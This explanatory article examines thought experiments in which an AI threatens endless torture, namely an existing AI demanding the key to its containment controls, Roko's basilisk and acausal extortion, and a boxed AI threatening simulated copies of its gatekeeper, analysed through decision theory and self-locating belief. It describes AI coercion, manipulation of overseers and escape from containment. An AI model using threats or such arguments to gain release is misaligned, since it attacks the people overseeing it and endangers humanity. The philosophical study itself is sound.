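# Threats of Endless Torture from an AI: Whether to Refuse, Whether a Human Could, and Whether Giving In Could Be Right

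## The three forms of the threat and the terms needed to discuss it

Threats of endless torture from an artificial intelligence (AI) are the subject of a small group of thought experiments in decision theory and moral philosophy. In each, an AI far more capable than any human threatens to torture a person forever unless that person gives up something of enormous value, which in the most extreme case is the survival of humanity. No existing system could carry out such a threat, because it would need a way to keep a human body, or a running copy of a human mind, going indefinitely. Writers discuss these cases partly because they worry about what later systems might do, and partly because a threat this large is a harder test for theories of rational choice and blame than an ordinary robbery is.

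The simplest case is the open threat. An engineer holds the only key to the controls that keep an AI from taking over the world. The AI already exists and runs the building she is in. It tells her to hand over the key and admits that humanity will die out if she does. If she refuses, it will keep her alive and torture her forever.

In the threat from the future, a person imagines an AI that does not exist yet but will one day punish those who knew it might exist and did not help create it. The best-known version is Roko's basilisk, named after the legendary reptile that kills with a glance, because just hearing the argument would supposedly put the hearer in danger. Any influence such an AI had on the present would be acausal, meaning that it would work through one agent's model or prediction of another, with no signal passing between them.

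In the threat to copies, the AI already exists but is confined to a "box", a computer whose only link to the outside world is a text screen. The AI claims to have made many exact, conscious duplicates of the person at the screen, each with the same memories and reading the same words. It says that any duplicate who refuses to release it will suffer. The person cannot tell from their own experience whether they are the original or a duplicate, so the threat seems to apply to them even though the AI cannot physically harm anyone outside the box.

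| | Does the AI exist? | Has it spoken to the person? | Who would suffer after a refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open threat | Yes | Yes | The person who refused |
| Threat from the future | Not yet, and perhaps never | No | Those who knew and did not help, or later copies of them |
| Threat to copies | Yes | Yes | Duplicates of the person, who may be one of them |

These differences affect what a person can do. The engineer can ask for proof or check what the AI controls. Someone worried by a future AI has nobody to bargain with and has worked out both the demand and the penalty alone. The person at the text screen could switch the machine off. If they hesitate, it is because they pity the duplicates or are unsure whether they are one themselves.

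### Where the cases came from

Two of the three cases took their familiar form in 2010 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and AI founded by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Early that year, the researcher Stuart Armstrong posted the threat to copies there. His boxed AI tells a man called Dave that it will make several million copies of him, put each in exactly the situation he was in five minutes earlier, and torture each for a thousand subjective years. It then asks how sure he is that he is outside the box. The philosopher Adam Elga had published a similar case, about a villain called Dr. Evil, in 2004. Vice's *How a Superintelligent AI Could Convince You That You’re a Simulation* later retold Armstrong's case with a trillion simulated people, who face endless torment if they keep the box shut and endless euphoria if they open it.

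The threat from the future followed on 23 July 2010, in a post by a user called Roko. He suggested that a benevolent superintelligent AI might have precommitted, or bound itself in advance, to punish everyone who had known about risks to human survival and had not given all their disposable income to reducing them. He meant an AI that followed humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", Yudkowsky's term for what a hypothetical algorithm would aim at if it pursued human goals while leaving room for moral progress. Roko granted that the punishment would be unjust. He also reported that one person at the Singularity Institute, the research organisation where Yudkowsky worked, had had terrible nightmares about the idea.

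Yudkowsky was furious in his reply, which LessWrong reproduces on its page about the affair. He called Roko an idiot and argued that thinking about distant blackmailers in sufficient detail is the only thing that could give them a motive to follow through. He said he was removing the post to spare people nightmares and to avoid giving distant superintelligences that motive, though he doubted that anyone foolish enough to try knew enough to succeed. He then deleted the post and the discussion under it, and banned the topic from the site for several years.

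In his later account, on Reddit, Yudkowsky wrote that it had never occurred to him that Roko's scenario might be right. He was shocked that Roko, believing he had found an idea that would get people tortured for having thought it, had promptly published it. He said he deleted the post because he feared that some unknown variant of the argument might work, and because nobody stood to gain from reading it. The two accounts are compatible, but the 2010 comment reads as more worried about actual blackmail than the Reddit one does, and an outsider could easily have taken it for partial agreement with Roko. Yudkowsky conceded that he had made an error in not making clear that yelling at Roko did not mean believing him.

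Many outsiders wrongly concluded that LessWrong's users had broadly accepted Roko's argument, and this belief is still common. Rob Bensinger wrote *A few misconceptions surrounding Roko’s basilisk* (2015) to correct it. Anyone with a few points of credit on the site could post there, so publication implied no endorsement. Other commenters promptly rejected Roko's main points, usually objecting that an AI which already exists gains nothing by punishing people for what they did in the past. The ban then kept users from explaining any of this. For several years the main source on the affair was RationalWiki, an outside site whose editors had trouble reconstructing the argument. In 2014, an article in *Slate* described LessWrong users as "freaked out".

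Bensinger was defending a community he belonged to, and neither he nor LessWrong gives figures for what members believed. But the opposite claim has even less support. According to LessWrong, the sources repeating it had cited no evidence except the moderators' own behaviour. The site's page also quotes a user, Gwern, as saying that only a few members seemed to take the basilisk very seriously. Still, some people do appear to have had nightmares about it.

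Roko was arguing against building an AI of this kind because it would punish people. Popular retellings also misrepresent this purpose, presenting the basilisk as a way to get people to fund AI research. One commenter objected that threats of torture were more likely to bring a mob with pitchforks to the institute's gates than to bring in donations. According to Bensinger, Roko replied that he was on the mob's side.

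### Threats and offers

An AI that wants something from a person could threaten them, or it could offer something in return, such as a cure for a disease. The distinction matters because many people who advise refusing every threat would accept a good offer. Yudkowsky already recommended that combination in his angry comment of 2010.

In his essay "Coercion" (1969), the philosopher Robert Nozick gave the best-known test for telling a threat from an offer. It compares what will happen to the person under the proposal with what would have happened in the normal and expected course of events. The proposal is a threat if the proposer will make the person worse off for refusing than they would otherwise have been. It is an offer if refusing leaves the person where they would have been anyway and accepting makes them better off.

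Most of the difficulty is in choosing that baseline. Nozick considered a slave owner who beats his slave every morning and one day proposes to skip the next beating if the slave does something for him. The proposal looks like an offer when compared with what usually happens, but it is a threat when compared with how the owner ought to behave. Nozick answered that when the usual course and the morally required course differ, the baseline is whichever one the person receiving the proposal would prefer. Since the slave would prefer not to be beaten, the proposal is a threat.

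An AI could try the same manoeuvre by starting the torture first and then proposing to stop. A stricter baseline rules this out by using the world in which the proposer had never dealt with the person. On this test, a threat is a declared intention to make someone worse off than that baseline unless they comply, made in order to get compliance, and an offer leaves them no worse off than the baseline. The engineer faces a threat, since nobody would be about to torture her without the AI. The scenario in Vice combines an offer of euphoria with a threat of torment. The test is somewhat less clear for the duplicates, who would not have existed if the AI had left them alone, but it is hard to believe that eternal torment is no worse than never having lived.

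### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory studies how an agent ought to choose, and most of it builds on expected utility. An act's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Theorists disagree about which probabilities to use. The standard illustration is a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published, also in 1969.

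A predictor has set out two boxes, one transparent and one closed. The transparent box holds $1,000. The closed box holds $1,000,000 if the predictor expected the player to take only that box, and nothing if it expected the player to take both. The predictor fills the boxes before the player chooses. Suppose that it is right 99 per cent of the time, whichever way the player chooses, and that the player values only the money.

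Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. The player's choice cannot change what the closed box contains. If the chance that the million is there is *m*, taking one box is worth *m* × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth $1,000 more, whatever *m* is. So CDT recommends taking both boxes. According to LessWrong, CDT is the most popular theory among working decision theorists.

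Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act that would be the best news about the outcome. A player who takes only the closed box learns that the million is very probably inside, and can expect 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. A player who takes both can expect 0.01 × $1,000,000 plus the certain $1,000, or $11,000, so EDT recommends taking only the closed box.

Functional decision theory (FDT) also recommends taking one box, but for a different reason. Under FDT, an agent chooses as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that the procedure runs or that someone predicts it. A predictor this reliable must have modelled the player's reasoning in some form, so the reasoning gave the same answer in the model as it gives now. While EDT counts any correlation between an act and a good outcome in the act's favour, FDT counts only what depends on the decision procedure.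 Discussions of the basilisk often mention two older relatives of FDT, Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory and the cryptographer Wei Dai's updateless decision theory. The usual version of updateless decision theory picks the best overall policy for responding to whatever the agent might observe, rather than the best single act.

A threatener that can predict people resembles the predictor in the puzzle, because it can work out how someone would respond before deciding whether to threaten them. CDT treats a threat that has already arrived as a fixed fact, like the contents of the closed box. Under FDT, it also matters that a reliable refuser might never have received the threat.

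### What complying and refusing would cost

Once a threat has arrived, let H be the agent's loss if humanity is gone, and T the agent's loss if the torture takes place. Both depend on what the agent cares about. H may be small for a wholly selfish person, but it will be enormous for someone who gives every life equal weight.

| | The AI tortures | The AI does not torture |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | H + T | H |
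| Refuse | T | 0 |

An AI that has obtained everything it asked for may torture the person anyway. Let *p* be the chance of torture after a refusal, *q* the chance after compliance, T the loss from torture, and H the harm done by complying. Refusing then has an expected loss of *p*T, and complying has an expected loss of H + *q*T. Complying has the lower expected loss only when (*p* − *q*)T is greater than H.

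Suppose that H is 100, T is 1,000 and *p* is 0.3. If the AI always keeps its promises, *q* is zero. The expected harm is then 300 from refusing and 100 from complying, so complying is better. If *q* is 0.25 instead, the expected harm from complying rises to 350, and refusing is better. Doubt about the AI's promise can therefore remove the reason to comply, even if the threat is just as frightening.

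The sum assumes the threat has already been made, so it leaves out any effect that a policy of refusing has on whether threats are made. It also treats T as an ordinary finite number, which is doubtful for torture that never ends. Roko's original AI was supposed to be benevolent and wanted donations, so in his version a much smaller cost replaces H. H would apply again only if the AI that people feel pressured to help create would destroy humanity.

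### Four questions that come apart

Discussions of these cases often conflate four questions: whether the AI would carry out the threat, whether giving in is rational, whether a human being could actually refuse, and whether giving in would be wrong. A threat is credible when the threatener would have reason to carry it out after a refusal, or is bound to do so. Even if a threat is not credible, the other questions remain, because the person under threat has to act on what they know, and they may know too little to tell.

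Suppose the AI threatening the engineer is bluffing and has no means of torturing anybody for long. It has shown her faked recordings so convincing that she puts *p* at 0.9, and she trusts it to spare her if she complies. She cares mainly about her own fate, so for her H is 100 and T is 1,000. Her expected loss is then 900 if she refuses and 100 if she complies, so giving in is rational by her own values, even though the AI would never carry out the threat. She could still refuse, since she once held out through weeks of brutal interrogation. Giving in would also be wrong on most moral views, because everyone else would die as a result.

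If terror instead overwhelmed her within a minute, the AI would still be bluffing, the arithmetic would be the same, and humanity would still die if she handed over the key. But she would be unable to refuse, which would weaken the case for blaming her. A plea of duress would be relevant to that question of blame.

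## Whether a future AI would have reason to carry out the threat

Suppose the engineer refuses the AI's demand and destroys the key. Torturing her would then take up equipment and attention without bringing the key back, so an AI that cares only about taking over the world would have no reason to carry out its threat. The classic treatment of this problem is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued in 1980), by the economist Thomas Schelling. On Schelling's account, someone who makes a threat announces that he will do something he would plainly prefer not to do when the time comes. A victim who sees this may decide that he is bluffing.

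The engineer is in more danger while the key still exists. In *credible commitments*, the political scientist Branislav Slantchev (2014) distinguishes threats meant to deter people from acting from those meant to compel them to act. A demand for a key is meant to compel, and torture can serve that purpose directly, because the AI can hurt her until she gives in. But the same purpose gives the AI a reason to stop once she hands over the key or it learns that she no longer can, so it doesn't give the AI a reason to torture her forever.

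Schelling observed in *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his later book *Arms and Influence*, that nations sometimes bluff, and sometimes make threats in earnest but change their minds when they have to act. An AI that had threatened endless torture would have to decide every day whether to continue, and stopping would always save some resources. The saving might be tiny, though. A human kidnapper runs short of money and nerve, but a very capable AI might need very few resources to keep the torture going. It might also continue out of spite or because of a fault in its design. The lack of any gain from the torture therefore makes the threat less credible, but the engineer cannot treat it as empty.

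The AI's promise to spare her is no more reliable than its threat, since nothing obvious would make it keep that promise once it has the key. Whether complying makes torture less likely depends on what kind of AI she faces.

| What the AI is like | Torture after a refusal? | Torture after compliance? | Does complying protect her? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical, and the key is gone | No | Not applicable | She can no longer comply |
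| Practical, and it still needs the key | Yes, until she gives in | No | Yes, but so would destroying the key |
| Cruel for its own sake | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bound to keep both its threat and its promise | Yes | No | Yes |

The AI she ought to obey, on purely selfish grounds, is one that reliably punishes refusal and just as reliably keeps its promises.

### What a reputation or a binding commitment could change

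Reputation could give the AI a reason to carry out its threats and to spare people who comply. Suppose ten engineers at different sites each hold a key, and each can see what happens to the others. If the AI tortures the first one who refuses, the rest may give in, and they have more reason to trust that giving in will protect them if they have seen it spare someone who complied. The resources it spends torturing one person could then gain it several keys.

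A reputation for carrying out threats helps the AI only while there are more people to threaten. It gains nothing by torturing the tenth and last engineer. If she knows that, torturing the ninth will not frighten her, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier engineer. Game theorists call this the chain-store paradox. In practice, a little doubt can make the threat credible again, because engineers who suspect that the AI may simply be vindictive will take an early act of torture as evidence that it is. But if the AI's success means human extinction, it will soon have no need for a reputation among humans, and so almost no reason to keep its promise to spare the last person who complies.

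The other possibility is a binding commitment. Slantchev lists three ways to make a commitment credible: reducing one's freedom of action, changing one's future payoffs, and manipulating risk. An AI could reduce its freedom by building a separate machine that starts the torture automatically after a refusal and that the AI cannot switch off. It could change its payoffs by altering its goals so that breaking its word would be worse for it than carrying out the torture. It could manipulate risk by starting a process that it might lose control of unless the engineer complied quickly.

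Some commitments are credible without any mechanism to enforce them. Schelling noted that when Churchill said the British would fight on the beaches, nobody imagined that he had first checked carefully whether this was the right policy. People believed him because countries defend their homeland almost by reflex. An AI whose training had left it with a reflex to retaliate would be frightening for the same reason.

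The engineer would still need to know that the commitment was real. The AI could show her the automatic machine's code, but she could not check that the machine would run it. A convincing display would be much easier to produce than a real commitment and would leave the AI free to do as it liked afterwards. How much the victim would suffer also does not determine whether the threatener, once refused, would rather carry out the threat or drop it. Slantchev disproves the common claim that a threat is credible only if it would hurt the victim more than the threatener.

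### How Roko's argument is supposed to work

An AI that does not exist yet has no reputation and cannot show anyone its commitments. Roko's argument therefore depends on a different link between the AI and its victims, one taken from the theory of cooperation.

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In the version on LessWrong, each gets $10 if both cooperate and $1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. Defecting pays more whatever the other player does, so CDT recommends it, and two followers of CDT end up with $1 each. But suppose a player faces an exact copy of themselves. Both will make the same choice, so they will get either $10 each or $1 each, and it seems foolish to defect. Yudkowsky designed timeless decision theory to get the $10 in such cases. Two of its followers can cooperate without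 communicating, provided each knows the other follows the theory too.

According to LessWrong, Roko noticed that this method of cooperating could seemingly be used for blackmail. Suppose the earlier agent is Alice and the later one is Bob, a program that will do things Alice likes if she has left him a large sum of money, and things she dislikes if she has not. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly and is certain that he will exist one day. She therefore knows what he will do, so she has a reason to leave the money even though Bob has never spoken to her.

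If Bob follows causal decision theory (CDT), the scheme fails because Alice has either left the money or not by the time he runs, so punishing her would gain him nothing. Alice can see this in his code and ignore him. But if Bob follows timeless or updateless decision theory, he can reason that Alice is in effect running a copy of his code in her head when she models him accurately. His decision to punish and her decision to pay are then linked, much like the choices of two copies of the same agent in the prisoner's dilemma.

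Roko put a benevolent future AI in Bob's place and people who worry about human survival in Alice's. He thought the AI would especially target those who had considered his argument, since they had a better chance of simulating its reasoning. His conclusion requires four premises:

1. The AI will exist, and it would prefer to have existed sooner.
2. A person today can model the AI well enough for the person's choice and the AI's choice to be linked.
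3. The AI needs to punish people in order to get their help.
4. Punishing them costs the AI less than their help is worth.

### Which AI, and what would it want?

A benevolent AI might well wish that it had arrived sooner. About 150,000 people die every day, and LessWrong users who discussed the basilisk counted those lives as the gain from each day sooner that the AI arrived. Yudkowsky rejected the rest of Roko's scenario because torture and blackmail are contrary to ordinary human values. He thought it obvious that an AI built to pursue those values would never use them.

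Later versions replace the benevolent AI with one that has some other goal, which it could pursue further if it had started sooner or existed in more possible worlds. This is a reasonable guess about many goals, but it leaves open which AI people should try to please. If one possible AI will punish those who did not help create it, and a rival will punish those who did, then helping the first exposes a person to punishment by the second. Other possible AIs might reward people for refusing to be blackmailed, or might have no interest in the matter. Nobody knows enough about these possible AIs to work out a demand they would all agree on.

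The ordinary basilisk's fame among people today has very little effect on which AI someone eventually builds, so being the best known of these imagined AIs is little reason to expect people to settle on it. A commenter on LessWrong pointed out a further difficulty. People who don't help would have something to fear from those who do only if the helpers were building an AI that punishes non-helpers. People would first have to coordinate on building that strange and menacing kind of AI, and almost everyone has good reason not to.

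### Why a bluff would be cheaper

Yudkowsky gave his main reply to Roko in a 2014 Reddit comment, which LessWrong reproduces. He did not think the question was settled by the usual objection that punishment would come too late. He rejects causal decision theory (CDT), and most theories that allow cooperation in a one-off prisoner's dilemma also weaken this objection to the basilisk.

Yudkowsky's more important point was that the AI could bluff. If an AI can influence people in the past at all, its best outcome is for them to believe that it will torture them, without it spending the resources to do so. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is like persuading the other player to cooperate and then defecting. A player can rule out that trick only by knowing the other extremely well. Two AIs that both wanted to cooperate, and knew a great deal about each other, might manage it. Yudkowsky thought that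 nobody on Earth, including himself, knew enough to get themselves blackmailed in this way even if they tried. He also asked why anyone would try, since success would only give the blackmailer an incentive to carry out its threat.

A little arithmetic shows how strong this objection is. Let G be the value to the AI of one person's help, and C the cost of torturing one person who refuses. Let *a* be the chance that a person helps if the AI really would punish refusal, and *b* the chance that they help if it is bluffing. An AI that really punishes can expect *a*G − (1 − *a*)C from each person, while a bluffer can expect *b*G. Punishing is better only if

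(*a* − *b*)G > (1 − *a*)C.

If people cannot tell a bluffer from a punisher, *a* and *b* are equal, and the left side is zero. Bluffing is then better for the AI than punishing, no matter how valuable the help is, as long as some people refuse and torturing them has any downside for the AI.

A reader of Raemon (2023), *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, an essay by a LessWrong moderator, raised the fair point that real torture might make people slightly more likely to help, and that a slight effect might be enough. If G is a million, C is one and *a* is 1 per cent, the AI gains by punishing as soon as *a* exceeds *b* by about one in a million. The bluffing objection is therefore decisive only if real torture has no effect on whether people help, or too small an effect to make punishing worthwhile.

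The threat could also reduce the AI's chance of existing. If some people really could tell which possible AIs would torture them, they would have an excellent reason to prevent anyone from building those AIs, as Roko himself concluded. For someone who reacts as he did, *a* is smaller than *b*.

The AI's own decision theory matters too, because an AI that follows CDT will not punish people for choices they have already made. It might see that a reputation for keeping threats would be useful and modify itself to keep them. But it would judge this change by its causal effects, so it would have reason to keep only threats that could still influence somebody after the change. They could not influence people who had made up their minds years before.

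### Whether punishment would be worth its cost

Even an AI that could influence the past might not need punishment. It could reward its creators instead, and people who believed in its power would have a similar reason to help. If most people ignored the threat, the AI would also have to punish far more people than it would have to reward. For example, if one person in a thousand helped, it could either reward that person or torture the other 999.

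A future AI could use both rewards and punishments, and it could bluff about either just as easily. But companies already pay people to build advanced AI, and many researchers do it out of curiosity or ambition. Roko has to show that the threat would bring in extra help, and that this help would outweigh the hostility a threat of torture would create.

The punishment might also be hard to carry out. Many of the people who heard the argument will have died before such an AI exists. The AI would then have to reconstruct them from whatever records survive, and the results might not be the same people. One person's contribution to the arrival of advanced AI is usually very small, which limits what the AI can gain by threatening them. These points don't prove that the effort would outweigh the gain. An AI with enormous resources might find both trivial, and the comparison would then depend on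 whether the threat helps at all.

### Acausal normalcy

Roko's argument considers only one AI and one victim. Andrew Critch (2023), in *acausal normalcy*, argues that this is a misleading way to think about acausal dealings. If distant civilisations can influence one another through reasoning, there are probably many of them, and working out which norms most of them could accept would be more efficient than striking separate bargains. Critch, an AI researcher who has proved theorems about this kind of cooperation, expects respect for boundaries to be one of those norms. He gives examples such as asking for consent before entering someone's house, and suggests that distant civilisations would ask before interfering with one another. Torturing people to extort their help would presumably violate such a norm.

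Critch also rejects the common assumption that acausal trade requires each side to simulate the other. A simulation of someone who is simulating you soon becomes a simulation inside a simulation, with no natural end. Short proofs can do the job instead, and he recommends a result called Payor's Lemma. Let *x* be the statement that both parties cooperate, and let □*x* mean that there is a proof of *x*. Suppose that the parties cooperate whenever there is a proof that □*x* would lead to *x*. In symbols, this is

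□(□*x* → *x*) → *x*.

If *x* is true, then "□*x* leads to *x*" is also true. So a proof of *x* would supply a proof that □*x* leads to *x*, and the parties would respond to that proof by cooperating. This reasoning is itself a proof that □*x* leads to *x*, so it meets the condition for cooperation, and both parties cooperate without having to simulate each other.

A reader who had been anxious about acausal extortion for about ten months commented under Raemon's essay that the switch from simulations to arguments made the idea a bit more scary. If a short proof can replace a simulation, a person might not need a superhuman mind to become entangled with an AI. But the lemma starts from a fact about how both parties behave, and each must be able to rely on that fact about the other. Nobody can prove such a fact about an AI that does not exist, or about an ordinary human being.

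Critch says that these norms are not laws of physics. Humans often treat one another badly despite sharing many norms, and he strongly suspects that AIs would not automatically discover and obey these. A commenter on his post added that a being that knew it was all-powerful would probably have no interest in cooperating. Acausal normalcy, which is a proposal about civilisations that nobody has observed, is a reason to doubt that extortion would be the usual practice among advanced minds, but it does not guarantee that every AI would refrain.

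### The recent case for the basilisk

On 26 April 2026, the LessWrong user Horosphere posted the essay *Roko's Basilisk may work on humans*. Horosphere had once dismissed the basilisk on causal grounds, with some unease, but found that it made sense after learning about functional decision theory (FDT). Horosphere observes that LessWrong's users agree that acausal extortion does not work on humans but disagree about why, and finds none of their reasons conclusive. Readers voted the essay down, but the votes don't identify a flaw in its argument.

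The essay's most interesting reply is that a human may not need a detailed model of the AI. Most of what goes on in a superintelligent mind has no bearing on whether it would torture a particular person. That decision might depend only on a short argument, and if a human can follow the same argument, that shared reasoning may be enough of a model. Horosphere suggested in an earlier discussion that a person can predict that a chess program will usually sacrifice a pawn before a queen without being able to predict its exact moves.

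Horosphere proposes that the AI could save resources by punishing people only in a small, randomly chosen set of the possible worlds in which it exists. The threat would still cover everyone, since nobody would know which worlds those were, but the AI would seldom have to carry it out. Rival AIs clever enough to make acausal threats should also be clever enough to cooperate with one another. They might agree to treat humans as outsiders, much as humans exclude animals from their own bargains, so that norms against extortion would protect only the AIs.

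The proposal to reduce the resources spent on punishment also weakens the threat. If the AI punishes people in only one world in a thousand, it uses a thousandth of the resources, but each person's chance of punishment falls by the same factor. Someone who understands the policy therefore has correspondingly less reason to obey. And if people cannot tell an AI that would punish them from one that is bluffing, even this reduced punishment gains the AI nothing, and it would do better to bluff and punish nobody.

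The AIs could coordinate, but it is not obvious why they would coordinate on extortion. The threat is supposed to make an AI more likely to exist, which generally makes its rivals less likely to exist, so their interests conflict. AIs that could reach a general agreement might also agree to ban extortion, since carrying out threats wastes resources.

A few months before the essay, Horosphere had asked LessWrong's users for a single, reasonably clear reason not to worry, and later judged that no very powerful one had emerged. The most direct answer was that the extortion works only to the extent that people choose to act on it. Few people do, so an AI has little to gain from threatening anyone. Another commenter developed Yudkowsky's point about bluffing, arguing that a person with only a vague philosophical picture of a superintelligence cannot distinguish an AI that must really torture them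 from one that merely needs them to think so, and that the AI would know this. As the commenter recalled, the AI researcher Nate Soares had once answered "Flatly: yes" when asked whether an AI could really be so sure punishment was pointless that its chance of being wrong was below one in 10<sup>24</sup>.

A third commenter listed the conditions for the punishment to take place. Enough information about the person's brain would have to survive, and the AI would have to think the person worth simulating. It would have to prefer torturing them to any other use of the simulation, for a motive that served no goal. There would also have to be no other AI able to step in and stop the waste. The commenter put the chance at about one in ten billion, give or take a factor of a hundred. Horosphere replied that the punishment would serve a goal, because it would be part of the policy that brought the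 AI into existence. Horosphere guessed that responding to the basilisk would change the chance of something significant by more than one in a thousand. Both figures are guesses, and they differ so much mostly because the two commenters disagree about whether the acausal link works at all.

Another commenter on the 2026 essay suggested that a better way to settle this would be to try to write, at least in outline, a program that reasons its way into being blackmailed acausally, and then check each step of its reasoning. People could then inspect the reasoning directly instead of arguing about what a superintelligence might find compelling.

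### The weakest premise

The rest of Roko's argument depends on the premise most open to doubt, that a person can model the AI well enough to link the person's choices with the AI's. Even if an AI wanted to have existed sooner and torture took very few resources, it would have no reason to punish anyone unless real punishment brought in more help than a bluff would.

Human reasoning follows the truth to some degree, so if an AI really would benefit from punishing people, slightly more people would presumably become convinced of that. But this link is weak, and whether the AI would benefit itself depends on how people respond. Being persuaded by the argument is also different from checking what the AI would do. Horosphere's essay accepts that if an AI could consistently reject this line of thought, then the human who believed it sound was mistaken. The human cannot rule that out. Even a person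 who was right about the AI might respond by trying to stop anyone from building it.

Cooperation is also a poor guide to blackmail. Horosphere asked why blackmail should require a detailed model if Yudkowsky thinks it can be rational to cooperate with a very alien AI in a prisoner's dilemma. Two would-be cooperators both gain if the link between them holds, so both have reason to make themselves easy to understand. In blackmail, the AI prefers to bluff, and the victim, who would be better off without the link, has no reason to do the difficult work that would make a bluff impossible.

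This objection depends on human limits. It applies to the case that has given people nightmares, in which someone fears an AI that nobody has built. It does not remove the danger in the open threat, where the AI already exists and can hurt the engineer in the ordinary way. It also would not automatically protect two advanced AIs that could read each other's code. A commenter on Raemon's essay agreed that extortion between humans and AIs probably fails, but still worried about what AIs might do once they existed.

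Raemon reported that about once a month a new user wrote to LessWrong in distress about such threats. Detailed rebuttals seldom helped, because each one left some special case to worry about, and the search for a complete answer kept the anxiety going. Raemon advised getting some sleep and exercise, talking it over with a friend in person, and seeing a therapist or psychiatrist if the thoughts kept intruding. One commenter added that a therapist would not need to understand acausal trade to help. Raemon also knew roughly a hundred people who took acausal trade seriously as a subject, and they were not worried about being extorted.

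## Threats to copies, and the chance of being one

The AI at the text screen already exists, so it does not need to influence the past. Its threat works by making Dave, the man reading it, doubt who he is. Philosophers use the term "self-locating" for beliefs about who, where or when one is, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. For example, someone who knows every fact about a building can still be unsure which floor they are on.

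Elga, in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, asked how strong such a doubt should be. His Dr. Evil is in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, planning to destroy the Earth with a bomb. The Philosophy Defense Force, which never sends false or misleading messages, writes to tell him that it has built an exact duplicate of him, called Dup, in a replica of the battlestation. Dup is having exactly the same experiences, including reading this message. The Force will torture Dup unless he performs the actions of surrendering within ten minutes.

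Dr. Evil has always been sure who he is, but Elga thinks he should no longer be sure once he has read the message. He remembers growing up as a young evil mastermind, but his duplicate, Dup, seems to remember the same childhood, so he cannot use the memory to work out which of the two he is. Elga concludes that he should think it equally likely that he is Dup or Dr. Evil, and that he should surrender to avoid the risk of torture. This holds even though nobody can reach the real Dr. Evil and he does not care what happens to duplicates. The threat in this story saves humanity, while the boxed AI's threat endangers it, but the reasoning about identity is the same.

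### Why the principle stays within one world

Elga's conclusion depends on a principle he calls Indifference. Suppose a person might be in any of several situations that belong to the same possible world and feel exactly alike from the inside. According to Indifference, the person should give each situation equal credence, or degree of belief.

Without the restriction to one possible world, the principle would absurdly require everyone to think it as likely as not that they were a brain in a vat, with a machine feeding them their experiences. But a world in which that is true contains different things from the ordinary world, and people can reasonably think it very improbable. Dr. Evil is sure that his world contains both Dr. Evil and Dup, and he only needs to work out which one he is.

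Elga recalls a story the philosopher Hartry Field used to tell. A maintenance man is dusting some brains in vats when he notices that the program feeding them their experiences is labeled "maintenance man dusts brains in vats". Unlike most people, he has good reason to wonder whether he is one of the brains.

### The argument from the coin

It is fairly easy to accept that Dr. Evil should have some doubt, but harder to accept Elga's argument that the odds should be exactly even. Elga makes this argument with a simpler character called Al. In a case called Duplication, researchers copy Al and his surroundings while he sleeps, and the next morning Al and the duplicate wake up in indistinguishable states. In Toss and Duplication, the researchers also toss a coin with a 10 per cent chance of landing heads, but they duplicate Al whatever the result. Since the coin makes no difference to the copying,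 Al should have the same opinion about who he is in both cases. Elga adds the coin because its known probability gives him something to measure Al's doubt against.

Elga makes three claims about what Al should believe when he wakes up after the toss:

1. His credence in heads should be 10 per cent.
2. If he then learned that he was Al, his credence in heads should still be 10 per cent.
3. If he learned instead that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and it landed tails, his credence in heads should again be 10 per cent.

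The last claim is the controversial one, and Elga defends it with a case called Coma. The researchers toss the coin and copy Al as before, but if the coin lands heads, they wake Al and put the duplicate into a coma, and if it lands tails, they do the reverse. Anyone who wakes up knows the either-or statement in the last claim. Before he went to sleep, Al gave heads a 10 per cent chance, and Elga argues that waking up tells him nothing new about the coin. If Al could trust his memories of being Al, he could announce with relief that Al was the one woken. But after tails, the duplicate would wrongly make the same announcement.

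The even odds follow with a little algebra. Let *a* be Al's credence that he is Al when he wakes up in Toss and Duplication. The coin has no bearing on who he is, so his credence that he is Al and the coin landed heads is 0.1*a*. His credence that he is the duplicate and it landed tails is 0.9(1 − *a*). The last claim requires that

0.1*a* / [0.1*a* + 0.9(1 − *a*)] = 0.1,

and this is true only if *a* is one half.

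### Is the argument circular?

In *A Bayesian View on the Dr. Evil Scenario* (2021), Azhar, Guth and Namjoo accept Elga's first two claims but argue that his treatment of Coma assumes what he is trying to prove. When Al wakes up in Coma, he is no longer sure that he is Al, and he knows that the coin landed heads only if he is Al. His opinion about who he is should therefore affect his opinion about the coin.

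Suppose Al starts out 90 per cent confident that he is Al. His credence that the coin landed heads and he is Al is 0.1 × 0.9, and his credence that it landed tails and he is the duplicate is 0.9 × 0.1. Both equal 0.09, so on learning that one of the two is true, he should raise his credence in heads from 10 to 50 per cent. Azhar and colleagues show that it stays at 10 per cent only if he began with even odds of being Al. He can consistently begin with any other credence, and the argument will then return that same credence.

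Elga replied by email that his argument is not circular if one accepts the claim about Coma as a premise plausible in its own right. Azhar and colleagues agree, but do not find the claim plausible in its own right. The practical difference is small, because they still think even odds are reasonable for someone who has no reason to favour either possibility. They also agree that Dr. Evil should surrender, as long as his fear of torture outweighs the thrill of his plans. If they are right, Indifference is a sensible default, but Elga has not proved it.

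### Other objections to even odds

Weatherson (2005), in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?*, argues that even a default of one half is too precise. He distinguishes risk from uncertainty, following the economists Frank Knight and John Maynard Keynes. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each of the 37 slots the same probability. A nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because we have no comparable basis for giving it a number. Weatherson thinks Al's identity is uncertain too. Al has no evidence either way, and that ignorance does not justify a precise 50 per cent. Al can still treat the two possibilities alike by giving each the same range, perhaps 40 to 60 per cent, or even 0 to 100.

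Weatherson uses a horse race to explain what goes wrong in Coma. Mack rolls a fair die to decide which of six horses to bet on. His neighbour Jane knows this but knows nothing about the horses. When she hears a party next door, she realises that Mack has won, so the die must have landed on the winning horse's number. Her opinion about the die is now as vague as her opinion about the race. In the same way, Al's precise 10 per cent probability for heads becomes vague once he learns that the result depends on who he is.

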